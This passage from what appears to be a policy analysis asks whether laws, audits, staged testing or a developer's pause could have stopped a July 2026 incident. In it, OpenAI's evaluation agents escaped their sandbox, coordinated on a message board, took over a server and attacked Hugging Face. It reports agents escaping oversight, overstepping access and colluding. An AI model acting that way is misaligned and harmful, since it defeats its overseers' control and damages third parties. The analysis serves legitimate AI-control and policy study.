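A decision before internal testing could have stopped the attack. One of the requirements suggested earlier was a sandbox that other strong models had failed to escape. Agents had already escaped in May, so applying that rule strictly would have kept the evaluations closed on July 7. But the people applying it would have needed to know about the escapes. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

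OpenAI could also have started the evaluation with fewer agents. Wijk and colleagues report that it launched tens of thousands. If it launched 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were about 4% of the total. At that rate, a first batch of 100 would have included about four such agents, with a 98% chance of at least one. The true chance would be lower, because agents often joined after finding others already there. But a few agents would have been much less dangerous than 1,200, and someone who read their records before launching the rest might have noticed the problem.

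Shorter runs would also have been safer, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. But testers might have missed the behavior in a stage with only short runs, so a cautious tester would have had to lengthen the runs gradually.

### Could an auditor have seen it coming?

An audit that began when the agents got online would have been far too slow. Wijk and colleagues needed six days on site and about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model to study an attack that had already happened. They relied on AI agents to read most of the records because there were so many, and those agents made mistakes. METR thinks a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

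An earlier audit had a better chance of stopping the attack. A check against OpenAI's own framework might have missed the problem, since the framework covers internal models only in some cases. An outside assessor judging whether the safeguards were adequate could have asked for a list of every place where agents ran without monitoring. ExploitGym had estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, so the assessor might also have asked what a very persistent model would do with a task it couldn't solve. No published evidence shows that anyone outside OpenAI did either before July.

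Even a good auditor might not have reported in time. The attack came about six and a half weeks after the agents first escaped to the internet in late May. If an independent verification organization (IVO) reported every six months, as the FRONTIER Act would require, there would be about a one in four chance of a report falling in that period. An evaluator working inside the company every day might have heard about the message board from the team that saw it, but only if that team thought it worth mentioning.

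### Reports and emergency orders

If the reporting period had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would have required a report by July 23 and the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit by August 4, both well after July 13.

The timing is different if OpenAI had to report the July 5 takeover of its server. A 15-day deadline would have expired on July 20, after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, three days before the attack began, so it could have given officials a warning in time. But it is uncertain whether the takeover was a reportable loss of control, and an official would have had three days to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop.

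Hugging Face's public disclosure was also useful. On July 17, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, but did not suspect its own agents. After the July 19 alarm, the two companies compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. An OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's records. If the companies had compared these details on July 13, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they took over its research cluster, but it would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

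Officials could not have issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop the activity until someone had identified the company as the source, and by then its staff had already begun to stop it. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had belonged to a Chinese company. In that case, an American order might have had no effect even after officials identified the source.

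An order issued after the July 5 takeover could have come early enough to protect Hugging Face, but such an order would have been unlikely under the bills. The FRONTIER Act would have required the government to conclude that a failure of OpenAI's own server threatened an imminent catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require a catastrophe, but its testing exclusion might have ruled out an order. Officials would have needed a prompt report of the takeover and the power to act on a lesser danger.

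### The pause that ended too soon

OpenAI's own actions came closest to preventing the attack. After the July 5 discovery, it took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it knew about. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents found another way out the next day.

OpenAI repaired the server but hadn't worked out why its agents tried to take it over or checked whether they would try again. A longer pause might not have helped if the company had spent it on the same repair. OpenAI could instead have replayed the suspicious runs in a sandbox with no outside connection and restarted the evaluations only after the agents stopped looking for a way out. It had also preserved the old server's storage, so it could probably have read the agents' messages before resuming the evaluations.

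The June 27 alarm came two weeks before the attack and was an even better opportunity to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The June alarm was genuine, so the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted afterwards would probably have required a pause if the company had classed it as severe.

OpenAI would have lost little by stopping in June, because the research model had no customers. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 Sol and may have wanted to finish its tests, but no published evidence shows that this affected the decision. The staff more likely failed to see the danger. If so, liability or public pressure would have done less to protect Hugging Face than a clear rule about when to stop.

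### If the model had been public

In one hypothetical case, the same behavior appears in a hosted model with millions of users. Customers' agents get stuck on difficult tasks, find one another and attack Hugging Face. In another, the developer has already published the weights, and people who downloaded them run the agents on their own or rented machines.

The table shows whether each measure helps with each step of stopping the model, but not whether it acts fast enough. Where the answer differs between cases, the entries are for the July test, the hosted model and the downloaded model, in that order. "Maybe" means the answer depends on unclear wording or on how the measure is carried out.

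| Measure | Notice | Decide | Halt | Reach every copy | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | No | No | Maybe / Yes / No | Maybe / Yes / No | No |
| Staged deployment | Maybe / Maybe / No | No / Yes / No | No | No | No |
| Audit | Maybe | No | No | No | Maybe / Maybe / No |
| Incident report | No | Maybe / Yes / No | No | No | No |
| Emergency order | No | Maybe / Yes / No | No | No | Maybe / Yes / No |
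| Developer's own pause | No | Yes / Maybe / No | No | No | No |

With the hosted model, a kill switch would clearly halt the model and reach its copies, because the law would cover a product on sale and the copies would run on servers the developer controls. The June order against Anthropic showed that a company can withdraw such a model within hours. But programs that the agents had already left on other people's machines would keep running.

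Staged deployment now helps with the decision, since the developer can refuse to admit more users or return to a smaller group. A small stage may reveal the behavior or miss it, so that entry remains "maybe". Incident reports and emergency orders become more useful because customers' ordinary work isn't structured testing. An official who received a report could order a stop under the AI Kill Switch Act, which also requires the government to check that the company has complied.

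A developer is less likely to pause a model voluntarily once millions of people use it. In July, OpenAI could stop the evaluation without interrupting anyone's service. If the model had been in wide use, the company would have had to weigh the danger to Hugging Face against lost sales and harm to customers who relied on the model.

The behavior should be much rarer in a public product. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in ExploitGym. But with enough users, there could still be many attacks. If 700 of 30,000 agents joined the July attack, the rate was about 2.3%. A hundredth of that rate would produce about 230 attacking agents in a million equally difficult sessions. The real number would probably be far lower, because most customers' tasks would be much less likely to lead an agent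 to attack.

For the downloaded model, every entry that varies becomes "no". The developer can't use its switch to stop a copy that someone else is running, or to find all the other copies. Staging can't help with noticing or deciding, because the developer doesn't see the sessions and has already made its last decision about access. An auditor can still test a copy and discover the dangerous behavior, so that entry stays "maybe", but the auditor can't confirm that everyone has stopped using the model.

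A report from the developer wouldn't lead to a useful decision either, because officials would have no single operator to stop. The developer couldn't obey an emergency order, so there would be no shutdown to confirm. Pausing work on the developer's next model wouldn't affect the attack.

The people running the downloaded model could still stop their own agents. An attack by hundreds of agents takes a lot of computing power, so a cloud company might also notice and cut off a customer who was renting its chips. Otherwise, Hugging Face would have to defend itself, as it did in July, when it closed off its systems before it knew whose model was attacking or whether that model was open-weight. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to help investigate, because the hosted models it tried first refused to analyze records of the attack.
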